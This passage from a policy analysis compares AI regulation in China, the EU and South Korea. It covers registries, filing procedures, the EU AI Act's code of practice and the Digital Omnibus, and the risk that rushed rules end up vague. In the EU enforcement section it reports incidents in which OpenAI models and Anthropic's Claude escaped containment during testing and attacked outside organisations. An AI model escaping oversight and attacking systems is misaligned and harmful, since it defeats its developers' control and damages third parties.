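None of these stories involves a rival government. Recommendation algorithms were also an odd choice for a country seeking recognition, because they hardly featured in international debates about AI and the rules don't contain the words "artificial intelligence". Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but it was taking too long, and they described going first as an added difficulty. Sheehan concludes that leading the world in AI governance was a "nice-to-have". Officials' advisers might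 prefer to describe their work as practical, but that preference can't explain why the rules cover these subjects.

Sheehan notes, however, that Chinese leaders are proud of having some of the first binding AI rules. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2026 Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长*, the journalists 宋 and 温 (2026) call the companion rules the world's first at national level. New York and California already had laws on AI companions, so the claim would be false without the word "national".

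But Xi's initiative came after the first three sets of rules had taken effect, so it is poor evidence of why they were early. A permanent organisation in Shanghai also suggests a wish for influence at least as much as for status. And China has not tried very hard to be the first to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would bring the most prestige. Its cabinet said in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft, and in July 2026 the country's main planning agency was still talking about speeding up the work.

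China therefore probably regulated early without racing to be first, so its rules help separate the effects of haste from those of rivalry. The 2019 rules on video support the claim that hurried rules are vaguer, but public anger at an app caused the hurry. The CAC also fixed the vagueness three years later by replacing those provisions with much more detailed ones.

The deep synthesis rules, by contrast, were early but not hasty. In 2019 the CAC had asked an industry alliance to study deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and a committee there spent its first year collecting examples, holding workshops and drafting technical requirements. Officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single set of rules. Companies also had time to lobby. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published a report in 2020 arguing that "deep synthesis" was a fairer term than "deepfake". Regulators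 adopted the term with a broader definition, so Tencent may have helped to extend the rules to AI-generated text. Despite this preparation, ChatGPT made the rules look inadequate within a week.

### How the algorithm registry works

The 2022 rules created a registry of algorithms, which most of the later rules reuse. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. The rules don't define these criteria closely, and companies were unsure who had to file. The first 30 filings, published in August 2022, included search filters and apps that recommend parenting tips.

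The public part of a filing is usually about a page long and very general. Weibo, a social media platform, wrote that it ranks hot topics by adding up their popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplying by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du (2022) point out in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an outsider could have guessed this. They found in the registry's user manual that the CAC requires more detail than the public sees. Companies must name their training datasets and the sources, disclose any use of biometric or personal information, and upload a security assessment they write themselves. They don't appear to have to hand over their code.

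Companies must file recommendation algorithms within ten working days after the service starts, so they notify the CAC rather than ask its permission. Filing could still be burdensome, since some companies had to make more than five filings for one app.

Generative AI changed this, although the rules of August 2023 simply refer back to the earlier filing procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the CAC had set up a second and much stricter process alongside the first. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model and wants to offer the public a chatbot that gives careers advice:

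1. The company files its algorithm in the original registry, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and submits its security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, and officials or their contractors question the chatbot before its release.
4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
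5. Once they are satisfied, the CAC adds the chatbot to its published list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number.

A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's approved model needs only a simpler registration with the local office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the two parallel filings were still in place that year.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Sheehan thinks officials in effect run a licensing system by withholding acceptance until a model seems safe enough. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's account mostly supports Sheehan. One lawyer said a company can't really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, but the company can't launch its product in the meantime, so the effect is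 much the same as a refusal.

The companion rules also require providers to send the provincial office a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must verify that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. This gives the CAC a way to stop a service even if the provider ignores the agency.

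The number of approved generative AI services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications built on approved models. The approval process hasn't stopped companies from launching chatbots, but how many companies it has delayed or deterred is unknown because the CAC publishes only approvals.

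### The 2023 draft and the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in full as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The public had until 10 May to comment (Sun and Zeng, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*). In July seven government bodies issued a much less strict final version, the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

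| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI, and offering it to the public | Only services offered to the public |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make them more so |
| Copyright in training data | The data may not contain infringing content | Providers may not infringe others' lawful rights |
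| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Filing and assessment | All services offered to the public | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Banned output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |
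| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's scope was less clear than it appears in the table. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only developers and users who serve the public. The final text removed the doubt by exempting research and internal use.

The CAC fixed a flaw in the draft by removing two demands that no provider could meet, that training data be true and that chatbot output be true. Nobody can guarantee the truth of everything on the millions of websites used to train a language model, and chatbots make things up. If the CAC had kept these clauses, every provider would have broken the rules from the first day, and officials could have punished whichever ones they liked.

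The softening did make the text vaguer, since "effective measures" could mean almost anything. A standards body started to fill the gap with a draft standard in October 2023. Sheehan reports that less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft standard also limited how often a model could refuse to answer. The standards body published a final version in February 2024, and it became a national standard in November 2025. The rules therefore lost some technical depth for a few months, but providers then had firmer figures to work with than the draft rules had offered.

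Some of the other changes look more like a retreat. The final text dropped the three-month deadline, which an inspector could have checked, at least roughly. It also dropped the fine, which was too small to worry a large company, but without it officials could only issue warnings or order suspensions where no other law applied. The exemption for internal use is reasonable for a laboratory, but it also covers an employer that uses its own chatbot to assess job applicants.

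Sheehan writes that economic and technological changes in those months were altering how officials weighed political control against developing AI. The final text fits that explanation, since it relaxed duties that were expensive for the industry but still required providers to uphold "socialist core values" and keep out subversive content. The companion rules of 2026 restored fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and added fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that endanger people's lives or health and cause harm.

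### Strong powers and vague duties

Fines that small are hardly a threat, so enforcement in China depends on the power to keep products off the market. Officials use this power widely. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the same law firm's newsletter. That is over six times the combined number of approved services and registered applications. Either a great many products are unregistered or the CAC counts products very loosely, and outsiders can't tell which.

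The companion rules show that fear of suspension can lead companies to withdraw features. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both announced that, on the day the rules took effect, they would shut down the feature that let users build their own AI characters. Tencent removed a similar feature two weeks before that date. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the companies were worried about the cost of complying and uncertain about the risks. He added that people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction, so it is hard to know which services the rules cover.

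Uncertainty about coverage had the opposite effect under New York's Local Law 144, where most employers published nothing. This is probably because New York's employers had little to fear from the city if they guessed wrong, while the Chinese companies faced a regulator that could suspend their service and that they would have to deal with again for their next model. Vague rules can be easy to enforce if the authority is powerful enough, but companies may then withdraw harmless products along with harmful ones. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, the CAC identified only one as a companion service.

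The companion rules also imposed duties before the standards that explain them existed. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reports that Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said on the day the rules took effect that supporting standards still had to be written. Some duties, such as reminding users after every two hours how long they have been talking, need no standard. But providers must also avoid pleasing users "excessively", and there is no agreed way to measure that.

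Even the standard for chatbots is less precise than it looks. In the 2024 version, a tester draws at least 1,000 questions, and the model passes if 90% of its answers are acceptable. Two testers could reasonably disagree about whether an answer upholds socialist core values, which is a more subjective question than the impact ratio New York's auditors calculate. The testers' superiors could also change which answers are acceptable at short notice.

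Political content is the CAC's main concern. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials look first at what a chatbot says on sensitive subjects, though no official document lists their tests. The standard also covers other matters, including discrimination, but a model could be approved mainly because it avoids politics. The officials may not have been equipped to test much else at first. In an early meeting about ByteDance's algorithms, they understood so little technical detail that the company's staff resorted to metaphors.

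Bit Wise's sources also said that the procedures were informal and kept changing, so one company's experience was a poor guide for others. *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026) describes the companion rules with the official phrase "small, fast, agile" lawmaking. Rules made quickly are easier to correct, but companies have to keep up with each version, and neither a legislature nor the public can easily check why officials made a change.

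### What other governments could borrow

Sheehan argues that governments can learn from the structure of China's rules without accepting their political content. A registry is the best candidate because it gives officials a list of the systems in use and a reason to meet the people who build them, and each new law can require a little more information. Chinese officials may have taken the idea partly from abroad, since one of the experts they consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

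New York's directory, though, was meant to show citizens what their government was doing, while China's is mostly meant to show the government what companies are doing. The rules were similarly one-sided for delivery workers, who gained some protection from the companies' algorithms but none from the police. After the new rules, an engineering manager at one of the delivery companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan wrote in its filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. But police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, and anecdotal evidence suggests that the work remained gruelling.

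China's ability to revise rules quickly would be harder to copy. Its regulators revise their AI rules often enough to comfortably pass the threshold in the timing example, because no parliament has to agree. A democracy could give an agency similar powers, as Canada's bill would have done, but it would also want courts and legislators to supervise the agency, and that supervision takes time.

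## The EU AI Act, its late additions and its missing standards

The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and it took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Legislators had years to work on the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, because the Commission's first draft already covered them. They wrote the chapter on general-purpose models much later and settled it in three days of bargaining in December 2023. So far that chapter has worked better than the rules on high-risk uses, which is the opposite of what we would expect if haste produced weak rules.

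### The December deadline

The member states agreed on their version of the Act in December 2022, and Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023. Negotiators for the member states, Parliament and the Commission then met behind closed doors to reconcile the two. On Wednesday 6 December 2023 they began what they hoped would be the last session, which lasted 22 hours, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). Bloomberg's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023) reports that some negotiators dozed off and that the coffee machine broke from heavy use. The negotiators met again on Friday and reached a deal that night.

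The EU's internal market commissioner, Breton (2023), announced in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* that the EU had become "the first continent to set clear rules" for the use of AI. He added that the Act would help European start-ups lead a "global race for trustworthy AI". China's rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force for 21 months by then. Fortune (2023) described the EU's aim more carefully, as the first firm guardrails "outside of Asia".

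The deadline came from the EU's own calendar, though Breton clearly enjoyed being first. According to Newsday (2023), officials wanted a deal before Spain's Council presidency ended in December 2023, and they wanted Parliament to approve the Act before breaking up for the June 2024 elections. Fortune noted that a new Parliament and Commission might have demanded more changes and stalled the talks. Both dates would have been the same if no other government had been writing AI rules.

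People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Breton also opposed a long weekend break because it would give lobbyists more time.

The negotiators agreed on the main points that Friday and left officials to write much of the legal text over the following weeks. Member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, Parliament voted for it in March, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The negotiators had bargained hardest over general-purpose models and police use of facial recognition. The rules for hiring software had changed much less since 2021.

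### Two tiers of general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT made this gap urgent, but member states had been discussing such models since late 2021. The version of the Act they agreed on six days after ChatGPT's release covered general-purpose models but left the Commission to decide later which duties would apply.

Parliament proposed specific duties in June 2023. That November, the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead, partly because they worried about European start-ups such as France's Mistral. The negotiators compromised on two tiers of binding duties.

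The first tier covers every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers must document how they built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. If Shortlist runs on another company's language model, Shortlist's maker is entitled to that information.

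The second tier adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

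A common rule of thumb for the total is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came in several sizes, and the company trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

- The version with 70 billion parameters took about 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold.
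- The version with 405 billion parameters took about 6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above it.

This test is much clearer than most in early AI laws. A company can do the calculation before it starts training, and no one has to interpret a phrase such as "substantially assist", which caused so much trouble in New York. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass the threshold.

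But the threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The Act partly allows for this by letting a company argue that its model is harmless despite passing the threshold, and by letting the Commission move a smaller model into the upper tier or change the threshold without a new statute. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, which was to make decisions that officials can easily correct when they learn more.

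### The code of practice

The duties are much vaguer than the threshold. For example, a provider must evaluate its model with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but the Act names no tests. The legislators left the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

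The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who agree to examine four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and their safeguards against them. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

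An inspector can check whether a company met a five-day deadline, but other parts of the code let companies decide how much risk is acceptable, though they have to justify their choice. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions about whether to release them.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta did not. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but have to show in some other way that they do.

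Signing the code gives less protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removed the Commission's power to give a code legal force throughout the EU. The code can therefore help the AI Office judge whether Meta is complying, but the Commission can't impose it on Meta.

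### Why the high-risk duties depended on standards

The high-risk duties are also vague, but nobody had filled in the details by the time companies needed them. Shortlist's maker must check the program's training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the program must be appropriately accurate. If its impact ratio for women were 0.6, as in the New York example, the maker couldn't tell from the Act whether that was too low, or whether to use that measure at all. Yet the maker must assess the program itself and declare that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it in the EU.

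Makers of face recognition and other biometric systems would have had a worse problem. They can assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute, called common specifications. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to test products. If the standards are late and the member state has no agency to approve notified bodies, a company might have no practical way to sell its system legally.

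The EU AI Act's final text and its standards were both late. The text appeared only nine months before the standards were due, and a European standard usually takes about three years. The experts drafting the standards also had to reach a consensus across many countries and industries.

The subject was also new. Engineers agree on how to measure whether a lift cable is strong enough, but there was no similar agreement on how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. Existing international standards on AI management were of limited help because they mainly cover risks to an organisation's own goals, not risks to the people its AI system assesses. The standards bodies shortened their procedures in October 2025 but didn't adopt the first standard until July 2026.

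The Commission also missed deadlines. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. At the end of July, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still listed them as a draft.

Member states were supposed to choose their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025 and tell the Commission which one would be the main contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission their main contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026). In some of the other 19 countries, a rejected applicant might have had nowhere to send a complaint about Shortlist.

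### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the obligations for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the new start date to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but the EU is again relying on standards bodies to finish on time. The final text tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time" but does not guarantee that they will be.

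The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring software were originally due to apply. Shortlist's maker therefore spent eight months unsure whether it would have to comply in August. If it prepared anyway, it paid for work that a less careful competitor could put off.

The law changed several of the Act's duties and powers as well as its dates. The table is based on the final text and on summaries by the law firms Cooley and Orrick.

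| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | The Commission must add similar requirements to machinery law by August 2028 |
| AI as a safety component | Broad definition | Excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people |
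| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Required from 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that a company says are exempt from the high-risk list | Company must register them | Company must still register them, with less detail |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that generate them, from 2 December 2026 |
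| Systems the AI Office supervises | Those whose maker also built the underlying model | Also those from the same corporate group, and those in very large online platforms and search engines |

Some of these changes weaken the Act and others strengthen it. The duty to train staff is now harder to enforce, because an employer can meet it with measures that achieve very little. The registration rule survived, although Cooley notes that the Commission wanted to abolish it, which would have left inspectors with no list of the companies that had exempted themselves. New York's inspectors have no such list under Local Law 144.

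The new bans respond to a problem that became obvious after 2024. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social media platform X over its AI tool, Grok, after sexually explicit fakes, some possibly showing children, appeared on the platform. It had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

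The ban covers systems intended to make such images and general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The rule is fairly detailed for one written in a few months, and it shows that the EU can amend the Act quickly when it wants to. The Omnibus therefore can't be dismissed as a retreat.

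The AI Office's wider role helps make up for the shortage of national authorities, but only for the large companies the office supervises. It can now inspect those companies' premises and recover its costs if it finds a breach.

### Prestige or ordinary delay?

The postponement could mean that EU leaders set the original timetable for prestige, so that they could announce the first comprehensive AI law with an early start date, whether or not anyone could be ready by then. The timetable could also have been an ordinary planning mistake that the EU corrected under pressure from companies and the US government.

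The Commission's 2021 proposal already gave companies two years to prepare, the same as the GDPR, so the period seems to have been more a convention than an attempt to beat another government. In December 2022, the member states asked for three years, which would have put the start in August 2027, only four months before the date later set in the Omnibus. The negotiators knew that some governments wanted more time, but still chose the shorter period for most of the Act. They may have done so partly for prestige, but they may also have wanted to protect people sooner.

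The EU has also postponed product laws that brought it little prestige. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices gave companies three years to prepare. The EU added a year during the pandemic, and in 2023 it gave many existing devices until 2027 or 2028, largely because there weren't enough notified bodies to certify them all. The AI Act had a similar problem, which can be explained without a race to regulate first.

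The US put pressure on the EU, but this doesn't explain the pattern of changes very well. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. If the EU had mainly wanted to please him, it would have postponed the duties on general-purpose models, since American companies make most of the leading ones. But those duties stayed in force, and the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on schedule.

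Pressure from European industry explains the special treatment of machinery better than missing standards do, since medical devices need standards too and did not get the same treatment. Companies had complained about having to follow two sets of rules. The complaint may have been fair, but a sector with less influence might not have won the change.

The delay probably happened mainly because standards were missing and authorities were not ready on time. Lobbying made the delay somewhat broader and easier to agree on. Prestige explains at most a small part of it. The timetable was still an avoidable mistake, because the legislators could have asked the standards bodies how long their work usually took.

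The chapter on general-purpose models was written later than the delayed rules on hiring software, but it did better because the number of organisations that had to be ready mattered more than the time spent on the text. The chapter applies to far fewer companies and has a single main regulator, and its code of practice did not have to pass through the standards bodies. The hiring rules were debated for years, but they need dozens of national authorities and a set of technical standards.

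### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office and national authorities can now enforce the bans, the duties on general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules. Providers must disclose that their chatbots are AI, and professional users must label deepfakes. Shortlist's maker has few duties so far, but it can already complain to the AI Office through one of its new channels if the provider of its language model fails to explain how the model works.

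The AI Office still prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) calls these its "first tool of choice". If talks fail, the Office can demand information, test the model, order the model's provider to reduce risks, or fine the provider. In serious cases it can take the model off the EU market.

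The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some providers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many providers had published little or nothing about their training data, although the duty to publish this information had applied to new models for a year.

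A company that ignores one of these "simple" requests can receive a second, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that too. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

The first hard cases came from incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems less than two months before.

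The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but it found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* has since confirmed the requests. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response.

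By 6 December 2026, the Commission had neither opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic nor announced any fine under the Act. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open investigations of both companies in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

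A staff shortage could slow these cases. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare. Still, a team of this size can do a lot if it focuses on the few companies with the most advanced models.

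The legal obstacle may be harder to overcome. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support that view, but they don't bind the EU's courts. They apply the duties on systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run.

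This problem is partly a result of adding general-purpose models late. The legislators put them into a law about products, and most products can't harm the public before someone sells or uses them. An advanced AI model can, if it gets out of the laboratory. The legislators had some idea of this in 2023, because the Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and other problems of control. With more time, they might have worked through such a case and written an exception for dangerous tests, though they had years for the high-risk rules and still misjudged how long the standards would take.

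## South Korea and Colorado, first in force and first in the nation

South Korean officials said they wanted to regulate AI early, and their law took effect while the EU was still negotiating the postponement of its own. Colorado's legislators also promoted their law as the first in the nation, though they had planned for Connecticut to be first alongside them. With the rules still unfinished in both places, South Korea kept its starting date but suspended the penalties, while Colorado delayed its law and then replaced it before it took effect.

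### What South Korean officials hoped to gain

The South Korean government wants the country to join the US and China among the world's top three AI powers, the "AI G3". Jie (2026), in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, reports officials' reasons for moving early. They saw a chance to influence international rules because the US Congress could not agree on a law and the EU was revising its own. They also argued that knowing the legal standards in advance would reduce uncertainty for companies. An international law professor in Seoul, who spoke anonymously, called the effort "a policy race for headlines, not sustainable governance".

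Two days before the law took effect on 22 January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, denied that the government was boasting about being first. But officials were also describing the law's safety duties for advanced models as a world first, according to Asia News Network. At best, this is true only among individual countries, since the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025. The newspaper Edaily (2026) called the law the "world's second" in a headline.

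These statements mix status, influence and investment. South Korea's market is probably too small to make foreign companies apply its rules worldwide, so its hopes of influence depended mostly on other legislators copying the law.

### From 19 bills to one law

The National Assembly began with 19 AI bills, which a committee merged into one text in November 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. Yoo (2026) calls the process rushed in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*.

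The crisis probably left members little time to debate the law, but it can't explain much of the wording, because the committee had merged the bills before the crisis began. The legislators had also decided to leave the details to the science ministry, which had about a year to write them.

### Three areas, two of them empty

The Act imposes duties in three areas. By the government's own account, two of them applied to nobody when the law took effect.

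High-impact AI is AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, transport and hiring. Companies must work out whether their systems qualify, and can ask the ministry if they aren't sure. If a system qualifies, according to Cooley, the company must be able to explain its results, draw up a plan to protect users, let people supervise the system and document all this. The company must also "make efforts" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but that wording makes the duty hard to breach.

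Officials said in January 2026 that the high-impact category covers only systems that decide without human intervention, and that no service in South Korea fitted that description. On this reading, an employer might keep Shortlist out of the category, though it looks like an obvious case, by having a recruiter approve each decision, even if the recruiter nearly always agreed with the program. This is odd because the Act requires human supervision of high-impact systems, yet adding a supervisor could take a system out of the Act's scope.

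The duties for high-performance models start at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations of training, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, trained with a little under 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is in the EU's upper tier but well below South Korea's threshold. Companies whose models qualify must manage each model's risks throughout its life and report to the ministry. Computation is only one of the criteria, and officials believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them all.

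That left the transparency rules, which require companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to clearly mark any realistic image, video or sound it generates. Other generated content can carry a metadata label that only software can read. A project manager at a medium-sized AI company told Jie that nobody knew how to apply the marks consistently across platforms and file types.

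### Too vague and too weak

The ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but didn't release it until 8 September, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The formal comment period began on 12 November, ten weeks before the law took effect. The September draft still didn't specify which systems were high-impact. Under the draft, the ministry would consider how widely people use a system, how severe and frequent its risks are, and what it is for. Yoo reports that the ministry did not release key decrees and guidelines in advance, so companies had almost no time to prepare.

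In December 2025, Startup Alliance, a startup support organisation, surveyed 101 South Korean AI startups. Jie reports that 98% had not begun formal steps to comply, while Lee writes that 98% did not feel ready. These findings differ, because a company can start work and still feel unready.

The survey's sample is small, and because the ministry had not finished the decree, the results may mainly show that startups were waiting for instructions. Some may have had little to do, since officials thought no Korean service was high-impact. But companies couldn't safely rely on that view. One person in the industry told Jie that the ministry had given only vague answers and that some companies had postponed launches.

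Civic groups thought the law was too weak and wanted independent oversight, meaningful penalties and stricter checks on biased algorithms and biometric surveillance. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's unclear wording would probably create loopholes. Lee gives the example of the sexually explicit fakes made with Grok. The Act would require only a label on such an image, though people can go to prison under another law for making one to distribute.

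Both complaints can be right. When it is unclear whether the law covers a product, a cautious startup pays a lawyer, while a careless one ignores the law because the ministry would struggle to prove that the product is covered.

The maximum fine of 30 million won does little to deter careless companies. It is 0.003% of revenue for a company with revenue of a trillion won, while the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3%. According to Cooley, companies can be fined for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. For most of the high-impact duties, a company in breach would therefore get an order first and be fined only if it disobeyed.

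The ministry also has the stronger power to suspend a service that threatens safety. Chinese regulators often use a similar power, and it can frighten large companies even though the fines are small. The South Korean ministry has put off most of the investigations it would need to use its own.

### Why the government didn't wait

Lim Mun-yeong, vice-chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, told the critics "We can't delay indefinitely", arguing that delay would hurt the country in the global AI race. Kim said that nobody thought the law was perfect, but that it had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion.

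Delaying the whole Act would have delayed its help for the industry, such as support for data centres, training and startups. Lawmakers say such promotion makes up 80% to 90% of the Act. But the Assembly could have started that support in January 2026 and the companies' duties later. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying implementation until January 2029. The government instead brought the whole Act into force and suspended the fines.

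This is the best evidence so far that a wish for status affected an AI law's timetable. A duty that nobody enforces protects people little better than one that hasn't started, but South Korea would have lost its claim to be ahead of the EU if it had postponed the duties. A less cynical explanation is that companies may prepare better for a law already in force, particularly if they can call a help desk, and that the ministry can learn from their questions.

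It is harder to show that haste made the rules vaguer. Six months after the law took effect, companies were still unsure which systems were high-impact, according to Edaily, so extra time by itself might not have produced a clear definition.

### South Korea's amendments and enforcement through 2026

Edaily also reports that an amendment covering public bodies' use of AI products and support for people at a disadvantage in using AI took effect on 21 July 2026.

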